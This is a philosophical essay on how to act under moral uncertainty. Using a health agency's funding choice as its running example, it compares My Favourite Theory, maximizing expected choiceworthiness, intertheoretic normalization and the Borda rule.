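If every theory on a list gets the same credence, the result depends on how finely the list divides the theories. With consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and contractualism on the list, each gets 0.25. Replacing consequentialism with act, rule and two-level utilitarianism makes six entries with one sixth each. This raises consequentialism's total from 0.25 to 0.5 without any new argument in its favour.

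It is better to decide how much credence the whole family deserves and then divide that among its versions. The result still depends on which theories belong together, and philosophers disagree about that. Parfit, for instance, counted his Kantian formula as a kind of contractualism. Copies are also a problem. If the director added a consequentialist theory built to match every verdict of T2, its credence should come mainly from T2 or T1, depending on how believable it is, and it should not get a full share just for being on the list.

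Even a careful division can change the result if the method for choosing uses only the most credible theory. Suppose the director divides T1 into a version that counts lives saved and one that counts years of healthy life, each with credence 0.20 and the same scores of 10, 6 and 0. The total credence behind those scores is still 0.40, but T2 is now the most credible theory, with 0.35. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point about someone deciding whether to kill one person to save ten. She starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in its rival, but the rival becomes the most credible theory once she realises that her utilitarianism comprises two slightly different theories with 30% each.

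The agency's three credences add up to 1, which leaves nothing for theories nobody has thought of yet. If the director reserves 0.10 for those, the credences become 0.36, 0.315 and 0.225. An unknown theory has no scores to put in the table, and the director has no particular reason to think it would favour A, B or C. Reserving this credence therefore doesn't change how the three known theories compare, but it allows for all three being wrong.

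### Using shares of opinion

Survey results are easy to use as credences, but a theory's popularity is not the same as its probability. An agency would have a better reason to use them if it wanted to represent the public's moral views fairly rather than estimate which theory is true.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, begin with shares of opinion and then adjust them to the circumstances. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. A utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict well. So for that option only, they multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.06, and leave deontology at 0.4. Dividing both by their sum, 0.46, gives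 about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. For saving the patient, the credences remain 0.6 and 0.4.

This procedure can lead the robot to choose an option that is worse on every theory. Here is another of their examples, with two kinds of utilitarianism. The last row is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the credence in its theory.

| Theory | Credence for saving insulin | Score | Credence for saving the patient | Score |
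|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

Saving the insulin scores one point more under both theories, but saving the patient has the higher average. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where women had higher admission rates than men department by department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

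The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. Women did apply to different departments, but a moral theory can't be more likely to be true in one room than in another. The robot's difficulty is factual, because it doesn't know how long the blockade will last. It could average the score for saving the insulin over the possible durations and keep the same credences for both rooms.

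### When no exact number seems right

The director may be unable to say whether T1 deserves 0.40 or 0.45. Sepielli, like MacAskill and his co-authors, allows for imprecise credences, such as a range from 0.3 to 0.7. But it is harder to say how someone should act on them. Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* discusses Adam Elga's argument that there is no plausible rule for acting on them.

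Having a range of credences in a theory can lead the director to make two choices that together turn out worse than the alternative, whichever theory is true. Suppose that exactly one of T1 and T2 is true, and the director's credence in T1 is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. An extra programme would score 15 if T1 is true and −10 if T2 is. Its average score is −2.5 with a credence of 0.3 in T1 and 7.5 with a credence of 0.7, so the director can't tell whether to approve it and declines. The next day, the director is offered a second programme with the scores reversed, and declines again for the same reason. Approving both would have scored 5 whichever theory was true, while declining both scores 0.

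Neither refusal alone was worse on both theories, so checking each choice for dominance would not have revealed the problem. Comparing whole plans is safer where possible. Precise credences don't always prevent this problem either. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that someone who always follows the theory they find most credible can make a series of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, on every theory they give any credence.

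Lennertz adopts the philosopher Sarah Moss's proposal that a person identifies with one precise credence when making a decision. The director could settle on 0.40 for T1 and use it for both programmes. Since 0.40 isn't the only reasonable number, the director would also be sensible to check whether 0.35 or 0.45 would change the decision.

### The possibility that nothing is right or wrong

Moral nihilism may also deserve some credence. Williams (2023) equates it with moral error theory, the view that moral judgements are claims about facts but, apart from trivial exceptions, none is true. If nihilism is true, the agency has no moral reason to choose any of its options.

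A column for nihilism should arguably be empty, because nihilists think that nothing is good, and an average with a missing score is undefined. One could give every option the same score instead, though nihilists don't think the options are equally good. With a credence of 0.20 in nihilism, the other three credences would then shrink to 0.32, 0.28 and 0.20. Nihilism would never change the order of the options, because it would add the same amount to each.

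Jacob Ross argued that a rational person may assume, when deciding what to do, that nihilism is false. William MacAskill replied in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that the principle behind Ross's argument conflicts with more plausible ones and leads to preference cycles, in which someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. He also argued that nihilism is a serious problem for averaging over moral theories, since any credence in it might make every average undefined.

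Theories on which many options can't be compared raise the same problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine someone who can either save a hundred lives or prevent one other person's headache. This person has credence 0.9999 in utilitarianism, which gives saving the lives a score of 1,000,000 and preventing the headache a score of 1. The remaining 0.0001 is in a theory on which nobody's wellbeing can be compared with anyone else's. One way to include that theory is to try every set of scores consistent with it. Since it doesn't rank the two options, one such set gives saving the lives 1 and preventing the headache a trillion. The credence-weighted average is then about 100 million for preventing the headache and about 1 million for saving the lives. Other sets favour saving the lives, so this method fails to rank the two options.

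They rescale each set of scores so that its spread matches the spread of the utilitarian scores. The tiny credence can then no longer outweigh the large one, and saving the lives scores highest. This doesn't help with nihilism, which has no scores to rescale. The director can reasonably leave nihilism out of the table, because if it is true, no choice between A, B and C could be a moral mistake.

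## Choosing between one favourite theory and a weighted average

Catholic theologians argued for centuries about how to act on doubtful moral opinions. In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina wrote that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. By "probable" he meant that strong arguments or respected authorities supported the opinion, so two conflicting opinions could both be probable. His doctrine, probabilism, soon became standard teaching, and Blaise Pascal attacked it in his *Provincial Letters* for encouraging moral laxity. Probabiliorists replied that a person may take the less safe course only if the opinion favouring it is more probable. Tutiorists held that a person in doubt must always take the safer course. Around 1900 a few theologians proposed weighing probability together with the importance of the law at issue and the good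 the act would do. They won little support, but their proposal is the closest of these to the method that many philosophers now defend.

Medina's rule would not help the health agency's director much. Respectable philosophers defend views like each of the director's three theories, so the director could presumably choose any of the three programmes with a clear conscience.

### Three rules and one budget

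The director can treat the most people (A), run a mixed programme (B) or fund the promised clinic (C). The director has credence 0.40 in the total-benefit theory (T1), 0.35 in the duty theory (T2) and 0.25 in the worst-off-first theory (T3).

The simplest rule is My Favourite Theory, under which a person should choose an option permitted by the theory they find most credible. Edward Gracely recommended it in 1996, and Gustafsson points out that many people already live this way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. The director finds T1 most credible, and A is best on T1, so the director picks A.

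The most-likely-right rule, or My Favourite Option, applies to options instead of theories. For each option, a person adds up their credence in the theories that permit it, then picks the option with the highest total. A is right with probability 0.40, C with 0.35 and B with 0.25, so the director again picks A.

Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness (MEC) also takes into account how strongly each theory favours each option. The formula is:

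Expected choiceworthiness of an option = the sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × the option's score on that theory)

| Option | From T1 | From T2 | From T3 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treat the most people | 0.40 × 10 = 4.00 | 0.35 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 4.0 |
| B: mixed programme | 0.40 × 6 = 2.40 | 0.35 × 7 = 2.45 | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 6.1 |
| C: promised clinic | 0.40 × 0 = 0 | 0.35 × 10 = 3.50 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 | 4.0 |

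Under MEC the director picks B, which ranks first only under T3, the least credible theory. B would still win if the director dropped T3 and divided its credence between T1 and T2 in proportion to their existing credences. It would average about 6.5, against 5.3 for A and 4.7 for C, despite ranking first under neither remaining theory. B scores fairly well under both T1 and T2, whereas A scores zero under T2 and C scores zero under T1. Choosing B falls 4 points short of the best option if T1 is true and 3 points short if T2 is. Choosing A loses nothing if T1 is true, but it loses 10 points if T2 is true and 5 if T3 is.

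MEC would favour A only if the director's credence in T1 were above about 0.61, assuming that the ratio of her credences in T2 and T3 stayed the same. My Favourite Theory would favour A as long as her credence in T1 were higher than her credence in each of the other two theories.

The two rules that pick A can also disagree with each other. If the director splits T1 into two equal versions, My Favourite Theory switches to C, while the most-likely-right rule still selects A. But the most-likely-right rule is flawed too, because its choice can change when the director loses an option they were not going to choose. If the clinic closes and only A and B remain, B is right with probability 0.60, since T2 and T3 both prefer it to A. Under this rule, the director should then switch from A to B. Elections have the same problem when a minor candidate splits the vote.

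### Arguments for the average

The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended something like the most-likely-right rule in 1992, but by 2000 he had moved to a version of the expected-value approach. The usual reason for that move is that the other two rules don't account for how much is at stake.

MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who must decide whether to seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. This person has credence 0.51 in a theory on which doing harm and allowing it are equally bad, and 0.49 in a theory on which doing harm is much worse. Refusing is a minor wrong on the first theory, while going ahead is a grave wrong on the second. Under both My Favourite Theory and the most-likely-right rule, the person should go ahead, which looks reckless.

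The case of Susan, a doctor, is even harder for these rules. She has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole dose would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half a dose each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks Charlotte's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as Anne's.

| Susan's choice | Only human welfare counts (0.5) | Both count equally (0.5) | Average |
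|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose is not the best option on either theory, so neither of the rules that ignore stakes can recommend it. Jacob Ross, an early defender of weighing the stakes, described the task as deciding which moral theory to accept as a guide. That description also fits Susan's case poorly, because neither theory would guide her to split the dose. She could accept an invented theory halfway between the two, but MacAskill and colleagues see no point in accepting a theory she knows is false.

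They modelled the case on Frank Jackson's example of ordinary medical uncertainty. A doctor knows that a patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. One drug completely cures the first condition but kills a patient who has the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost completely cures either. The doctor should obviously give the third drug, even though one of the others would certainly work better. If that is right when the uncertainty is about facts, it is natural to expect the same when it is about morality.

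This expectation is the basis of the main general argument for MEC, which Andrew Sepielli developed in his 2010 thesis and MacAskill and Toby Ord developed in a 2019 article. Expected utility theory, which weights the value of each possible result by its probability, is the standard account of how to act when uncertain about facts. It applies in the same way to biology, the weather and the stock market, so it would be odd if moral questions were the only exception.

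Someone may not know whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons in the relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, Sophie might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

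A person can assign probabilities to moral theories even though moral truths, like mathematical ones, could not have been otherwise. For example, someone who doesn't know the thousandth decimal digit of π should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7.

The argument supports treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, so it supports taking a plain average only if that is the right way to handle factual uncertainty. Lara Buchak and others think that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if this is right, people should be cautious in the same way about morality. This would strengthen the case for the agency choosing B, because B's lowest score is 5, while A and C can each score 0.

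### Whether MEC asks too much

Critics worry that under MEC, any sufficiently demanding theory would determine what people should do. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give a large part of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Nearly everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, so anyone with some credence in Singer's view seems to have a reason to give and no reason not to. Brian Weatherson, a leading critic of the whole approach, is deeply suspicious of arguments that move from a small chance that a view is right to a conclusion about what everyone should do.

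MacAskill and colleagues share his suspicion but blame the way people apply MEC in such arguments. If Singer is wrong, there may well be a reason to keep the money, because it would benefit the person who earned it. The decision therefore depends on how strong the reasons on each side are and how likely Singer is to be right. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. Common sense seems to require someone in a rich country to pay that much to remove even a one in ten chance that a child in front of them will drown. This suggests that the reason to give, if Singer is right, is at least ten times as strong as the reason to keep the money if he is wrong. A credence of 0.1 in Singer's view would then be enough to make giving the appropriate choice. The intuition fades when the money removes only a one in a hundred chance, so someone with a credence below 0.01 could keep it.

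They call this estimate very rough, but it shows that someone who rejects Singer's conclusion can use MEC without having to act on that conclusion. It is less reassuring for someone who finds his argument fairly plausible, since a credence of 0.1 is not high.

### A defence of following one theory

The averages in the agency's table make sense only if a point on T1 is worth as much as a point on T2. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman argued in 2014 that such comparisons are impossible, or at least arbitrary. Moral theories don't usually include a way to convert their units into those of another theory. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on another, then the objection that My Favourite Theory ignores the stakes fails.

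Gustafsson and Torpman also repaired some faults in the favourite-theory approach. If a man is equally confident in a pro-choice view and a radical anti-abortion view, and may follow either, he could sabotage a clinic on Wednesday because the anti-abortion view permits it, and punish himself on Thursday because the pro-choice view permits that. They therefore require him to follow the tied theory he has gone longest without violating. When someone's favourite theory ranks two options equally, they have that person follow the next most credible theory, to avoid risking wrongdoing needlessly.

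The problem of how finely to divide theories is harder to solve. Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the case of Tracy, who has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in the view that benefits to worse-off people matter more. She isn't sure exactly how much more, so her 0.98 is split evenly among 98 slightly different versions of that view, with 0.01 in each. She faces a choice between two distributions, and all 98 versions require the more equal one. But she has more credence in utilitarianism than in any one of these versions, so under My Favourite Theory she must choose the less equal distribution.

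Gustafsson responds to two possible reasons for the objection. The objectors may think that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that rule leads people in circles. Suppose three theories have a credence of one third each and rank three options, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Then Z is probably better than X, Y is probably better than Z, and X is probably better than Y. Someone who follows the rule and has X would pay a little to swap it for Z, a little more to swap Z for Y, and a little more again to get X back. Alternatively, the objectors may think that the 98 versions obviously belong together. In that case there is a sensible way to group theories, and a supporter of My Favourite Theory can use it.

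The second half of this reply is incomplete until someone states the grouping rule. Tracy's 98 versions look like one theory because they differ only in a number. It is much less clear whether act and rule utilitarianism should count as one theory for the director, and the choice between A and C could depend on the answer.

### Gustafsson's second thoughts

By 2022 Gustafsson had found a worse problem and concluded that we should reject My Favourite Theory. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, X and Y, and knows that a newly published paper contains a strong new argument for one of them. Reading it will raise their credence in that theory to 0.6. They will then choose between a bold option and a cautious one, with these scores:

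| What the paper supports | Option | Score if X is true | Score if Y is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| X | Cautious | 4 | 4 |
| Y | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Y | Cautious | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the paper supports, X or Y, becomes the favourite theory, and the bold option is better on that theory by 5 to 4. Someone who follows My Favourite Theory will therefore choose the bold option in either case.

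Now suppose X is true. On this person's credences, the chance that the paper supports X is then 0.6, so always being bold has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always being cautious scores 4. The figures are the same if Y is true. The person can therefore work out in advance, without comparing a point on X with a point on Y, that their policy is worse than always being cautious, whichever theory is correct.

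In this case, the contents of a paper affect which options a person has, which may seem artificial. Gustafsson therefore gives a longer version in which a separate random event determines which choice the person faces, and the result is the same. The person could avoid the problem by making a plan before reading the paper and sticking to it, but that would mean ignoring new moral evidence.

The most-likely-right rule has the same defect, as do several methods designed for theories that share no common scale, but MEC does not. After reading the paper, someone who uses MEC and treats the points on X and Y as equal scores the bold option 3.4 and the cautious option 4, and so picks the cautious one. MEC avoids the defect with any exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, as long as the person never changes it. Gustafsson, who had defended the main alternative, concedes that MEC may be the best available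 approach even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. He still leaves open that it might be irrational to be uncertain about morality in the first place.

### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Other critics think the whole search for a rule is a mistake. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues that a small chance of doing a grave wrong is a reason for caution only when the doubt is about facts. The opposing argument is an analogy with insurance. People insure their houses against fire although a fire is unlikely, and similarly, someone who is 90% sure that an act is a minor duty and 10% sure that it is a grave wrong seems to have good reason not to do it.

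Harman compares two people. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise at a shooting range, but there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She clearly should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He has been listening to a speaker who claims that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he gives this claim a credence of 0.1. Under MEC, Bob should break his promise if the wrong would be grave enough. Harman thinks that he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused just to be on the safe side.

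Barbara doesn't know whether she would be killing someone, whereas Bob knows everything relevant about the driving lessons and is unsure only about morality. Harman's own view, which she calls Actualism, is that what people should do usually depends on their beliefs about non-moral facts and on which moral view is *actually* true, not on how confident they are in various moral views.

Harman's main argument is about blame. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is medicine, but it is poison. She acted as she should have, given her beliefs, so she is not to blame for poisoning him. If moral beliefs worked the same way, it would follow, absurdly in Harman's view, that a sincere member of the Mafia who was certain that loyalty required him to kill innocent people would not be to blame for the killings.

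Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that moral truths are always accessible in principle, whereas some facts are not. For example, you may have no way of telling whether the pills you are about to give a friend are painkillers or rat poison. According to Hedden, blameless ignorance of this kind is an excuse but moral ignorance arguably is not, so the reasons for wanting a theory of how to act under factual uncertainty do not carry over to moral uncertainty.

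The example of the digit of π is a good answer to the point about access. Anyone could in principle calculate the digit, but someone who has to bet now and has not calculated it still needs a sensible way to bet. The director is in the same position if the budget is due on Friday.

Blame is more difficult. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone does not excuse someone. They think Susan has an excuse because she considered all the evidence and arguments available to her and still could not tell which option was right. Harman doubts that effort makes so much difference. Ethics is hard, she says, and a gangster could think about it for as long as most people do, listen to the objections, and still conclude that loyalty comes first.

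Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, gives a better reply that uses epistemic probabilities instead of people's own confidence. The gangster's certainty then justifies nothing, and Bob's 10% may be far too high. This works well as long as Bob has good evidence against the speaker. If he had grown up hearing almost nothing else, 10% might be a reasonable credence, and the original problem would return.

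Bob's case is persuasive partly because the reader is nearly certain that the speaker is wrong. Actualism is less satisfying when nobody knows which theory is true. It implies that the director should choose A if T1 is true and C if T2 is true, which may be correct, but the director can't act on it.

Susan's case suggests that both sides are partly right, because they use "ought" in different senses. Both of Susan's theories imply that she ought not to split the dose. She can accept this and still conclude that, given her doubts, she ought to split it. If "ought" had only one sense, her conclusion would contradict both theories and she would have to stop believing them, which she obviously doesn't have to do.

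Weatherson objects that a good person cares about helping people and keeping promises, and that caring about doing whatever turns out to be right is a kind of fetishism. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both. Weatherson also allows that people can sensibly avoid an act because it might be cowardly or unfair, which is nearly all the director needs. The director can care about the patients, the promise and the worst-off people, and be unsure how much each matters, without thinking about rightness in the abstract.

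There is also a threat of regress. The director might be unsure whether to use MEC or My Favourite Theory, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. People may be able to doubt any particular level, but it doesn't follow that they can doubt every level at once, and they lose track after three or four. MacAskill and colleagues suggest going up to the first level at which one has no doubts and following the rule there. They admit that this gives no answer to someone who is uncertain at every level.

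### Theories without numbers

Another complaint is that MEC favours consequentialists, who already talk about amounts of good. The method is not itself consequentialist. T2 scores A at zero because it breaks a promise, whatever the consequences, and the average treats that score like any other. But some theories do not come with scores, and how a person supplies them can decide the result.

Any moral theory that ranks risky options consistently enough, by the standards of expected utility theory, gives meaningful sizes to the gaps between options. For example, if a utilitarian thinks that saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two, then the gap between saving two and saving one is as large as the gap between saving one and saving nobody. Kant's theory probably does not give its gaps meaningful sizes. MacAskill and colleagues read him as ranking murder below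 lying, and lying below failing to help someone in need, and they doubt it makes sense to ask which gap is larger.

Consequentialist scores also tend to grow with the number of people affected. If the agency's budget could benefit ten times as many people, every T1 score might be ten times as large. The T2 scores might not change, because the agency would still be bound by a single promise to one clinic. If the T3 scores also stayed the same, A would average 40 and B 27.7, so the director would pick A. A defender of T1 would say that this is correct because more is at stake. A defender of T2 might object that the promise has lost most of its influence even though nobody has offered a new argument against it.

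MEC also has difficulty with theories on which some good acts go beyond duty. Suppose someone is certain that giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable but optional. If giving has the higher score, MEC makes it the only appropriate choice, although the person is certain that keeping the kidney is permissible. If both options have the same score, the calculation leaves out what is admirable about giving. MacAskill and colleagues would score giving higher when there is more reason to give, and they suggest that permissibility may need a separate theory.

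Absolute prohibitions are the hardest to score. Suppose the director has credence 0.99 in T1 and 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids breaking the promise to the clinic. Option A breaks the promise, and option B provides just enough money to keep it. If B scores 0 and A scores −300 under the absolutist theory, A averages 6.9 and B about 5.9, so the director breaks the promise. If A scores −500 instead, it averages 4.9 and the director keeps the promise. The absolutist theory provides no basis for choosing −300 over −500.

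Any finite score also misrepresents the theory. It implies that a large enough benefit justifies a small enough chance of breaking the promise, which a strict absolutist denies. A score of minus infinity avoids this, but then A loses if the theory has any credence at all, which is an extreme case of fanaticism. If forbidden acts instead score 0 and permitted acts 1, the prohibition hardly counts, and murder scores the same as a white lie.

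Absolutists already need some policy about risk, since anyone who drives to work might kill someone. One policy is to forbid an act only if the chance that it will kill someone is above a limit, such as 1%. The director could similarly drop every option that breaks an absolute prohibition in which the director has a credence above 0.01, and use MEC for the rest. For factual risks, such a limit has an odd result. Two independent acts that each carry a 0.6% risk of killing someone are both allowed, but a plan to do both is forbidden because its risk is about 1.2%. The probability of breaking a genuine prohibition does not build up in this way when both acts break the same prohibition, because that prohibition is either correct both times or neither time. It can build up when the acts break different prohibitions. If the director has credence 0.006 in each of two rival absolutist theories, and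 each theory forbids a different act, both acts are allowed separately, but a plan to do both is over the limit because it has a 0.012 probability of breaking a genuine prohibition.

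## Comparing theories that share no common scale

Treating the most people (A) scores 10 under the total-benefit theory (T1), and funding the promised clinic (C) scores 10 under the duty theory (T2). Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) counts these two scores as equal, but neither theory gives the health agency's director any reason to do so.

If a moral theory ranks risky options consistently, its ranking determines the relative sizes of the gaps between the options' scores. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The director could multiply every T1 score by 50, or add 7 to each, and T1 would have the same implications. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both measure temperature, but we can't convert T1 scores to T2 scores this way because the two theories differ on what there is to measure.

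If the director multiplies T1's scores by a number k and leaves the other two theories' scores unchanged, the averages become 4k for A, 2.4k + 3.7 for the mixed programme (B), and 4 for C.

| k | A | B | C | MEC picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.94 | 4.0 | C |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 | B |
| 3 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 4.0 | A |

C wins if k is below 0.125, B wins between 0.125 and about 2.31, and A wins above that. Three directors with the same theories and credences could therefore fund three different programmes just because they wrote T1's scores in different units.

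No choice of units helps with a theory that only ranks options, as Kant's probably does, because an average can't include a bare ranking.

### Whether real comparisons exist

Sceptics conclude that nobody can compare the stakes on different theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that people make such comparisons all the time. It makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic could answer that Laura has only moved stealing down her ranking of acts, perhaps below lying. But rankings alone can't easily explain why it seems sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken on the mere chance that animals have rights, since that reasoning depends on how *much* worse eating it would be. This is a fair reply, though a sceptic may doubt that the reasoning is sensible.

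Theories that differ on a single point are the easiest to compare, because the part they share provides a common unit. For example, two utilitarian theories might agree on the value of human welfare, but one counts only humans while the other also counts each animal at half the value of a human. On both theories, a world with 100 humans is worth 100. Adding 800 animals leaves it at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second.

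This method fails for other theories that seem almost as similar. Prioritarians, like supporters of the agency's worst-off-first theory (T3), care more about benefits to people who have less. Suppose a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length, while a utilitarian uses the length itself. Both think that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so we might assume that saving the second person has the same value in both theories. But the exchange rate between the theories then depends on whom we imagine saving. If a drug extends the second person's life from 16 years to 25, the utilitarian counts a gain of 9 and the prioritarian a gain of 1 (from 4 to 5), so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If it extends a life from 64 years to 73, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian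 units.

A third theory can sometimes make two others comparable. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether only pleasure matters, only artistic and scientific achievement matters, or both do. Abel knows how he would trade one against the other if both mattered, and he can use that rate to compare the two narrower theories. The director could do something similar with a view like Ross's, on which benefits and promises both count. If, on that view, keeping the promise to the clinic matters as much as treating 200 extra patients, the director can use that rate to compare T1 and T2. But on another mixed view the figure might be 20, and the director would then need a reason to use one rate rather than the other.

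Even a natural way of comparing theories can have extreme results. Brian Hedden considered a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, total happiness rises from 6 billion to 12 billion, while the average falls by 0.5. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, MEC favours the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters. Hedden thought this was crazy. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who examined such cases in depth, are inclined to accept the conclusion.

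### Giving each theory equal influence

If there is no true exchange rate between the theories, the director can look for a fair one. Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best available option as equally good, and every theory's worst as equally bad. If the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0, A averages 0.40, B about 0.74 and C 0.45, so B scores highest.

Lockhart's rule scales theories only by their extremes, which gives too much influence to theories that sort every option into two classes. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Applied across all her possible choices, the rule makes one lie as bad under the ban as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism. She therefore may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her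 family, and would still have to tell the truth if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer variance normalization, which equalizes how widely the scores spread out:

Normalized score = (score − mean of the theory's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the theory's scores

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. T1's scores of 10, 6 and 0 have a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 4.11, so A's score becomes (10 − 5.33) ÷ 4.11, or about 1.14.

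| Option | T1 (0.40) | T2 (0.35) | T3 (0.25) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treat the most people | 1.14 | −1.35 | −1.14 | −0.30 |
| B: mixed programme | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| C: promised clinic | −1.30 | 1.03 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

B wins again, and multiplying T1's scores by k no longer makes any difference.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives two arguments for variance normalization. A theory that scores every option equally has no effect on a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being all equal. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, theories have equal influence when their scores have equal standard deviations. The second argument adapts the idea of voting power. If we start with no idea how credence will be divided among the theories, a tiny increase in credence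 in any theory should improve the expected result by the same amount, judged by that theory's own standard. Only variance normalization satisfies this condition. Both arguments depend on choices that someone could reject. With another measure of distance, for example, the first argument supports Lockhart's rule.

### How normalization goes wrong

In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney objects that options nobody would choose can decide the result. Adding the option of spending nothing, which scores −5 on every theory, leaves B in front. But if it scored −5 on T1 and −1,000 on T2 and T3, the standard deviations of T2 and T3 would rise to about 435, their normalized differences over A, B and C would shrink almost to nothing, and A would win. T2 and T3 would lose their influence because spending nothing scored much lower on them, even though it was already wrong on all three theories.

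Equal influence is also a strange aim when a theory implies that little is at stake. If the three programmes would barely affect the worst-off people, T3's scores for A, B and C might be 0, 0.005 and 0.002 instead of 0, 5 and 2. The normalized scores would be the same, so the director would give T3 as much weight in this trivial choice as in a famine.

One remedy is to normalize each theory once across all the choices a person might face (the broad version), instead of separately for each choice (the narrow version). A decision about telling a lie can then be minor for a utilitarian and serious for a Kantian. *Statistical normalization methods* favours the broad version, partly because any narrow version can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A when the options are offered two at a time. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour the narrow version because hardly anyone could say where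 funding a clinic falls among all possible acts.

I think the broad version has the better case. With only two options, narrow variance normalization gives every theory the same gap between them, whatever the size of the original gap, so the option with more credence behind it always wins. For such choices, it is therefore identical to the most-likely-right rule and has the same defect Gustafsson found in that rule. It can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory. A fixed exchange rate avoids this, but the broad version offers little practical help in finding one.

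Neither version allows a person's whole morality to become less demanding. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who stops believing that art has value, then that other people matter, and finally that even his own happiness matters. Less seems to be at stake for him at each step. If normalization described what is really at stake, his own happiness would become more important each time he gave something else up, until he gave that up too and nothing mattered. This is a good objection to using normalization to discover true comparisons, but it has less force if the aim is only to reach a fair decision when no true comparisons exist.

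### The Borda rule

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, a voting method. An option gets one point for every option that a theory ranks below it, and those points are weighted by credence in that theory.

| Option | Points from T1 | Points from T2 | Points from T3 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
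| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The director needs only three rankings for this, not scores. Unlike My Favourite Theory, the rule also counts second and third places. In one of the book's cases, a judge named Julia is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has credence 0.35 in a theory that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. A second theory, with credence 0.34, ranks a retrial first and conviction last, and a third, with 0.31, ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Under both My Favourite Theory and the most-likely-right rule, she should convict. The Borda rule gives a retrial 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. A retrial seems the better answer because it is at least second best on every theory.

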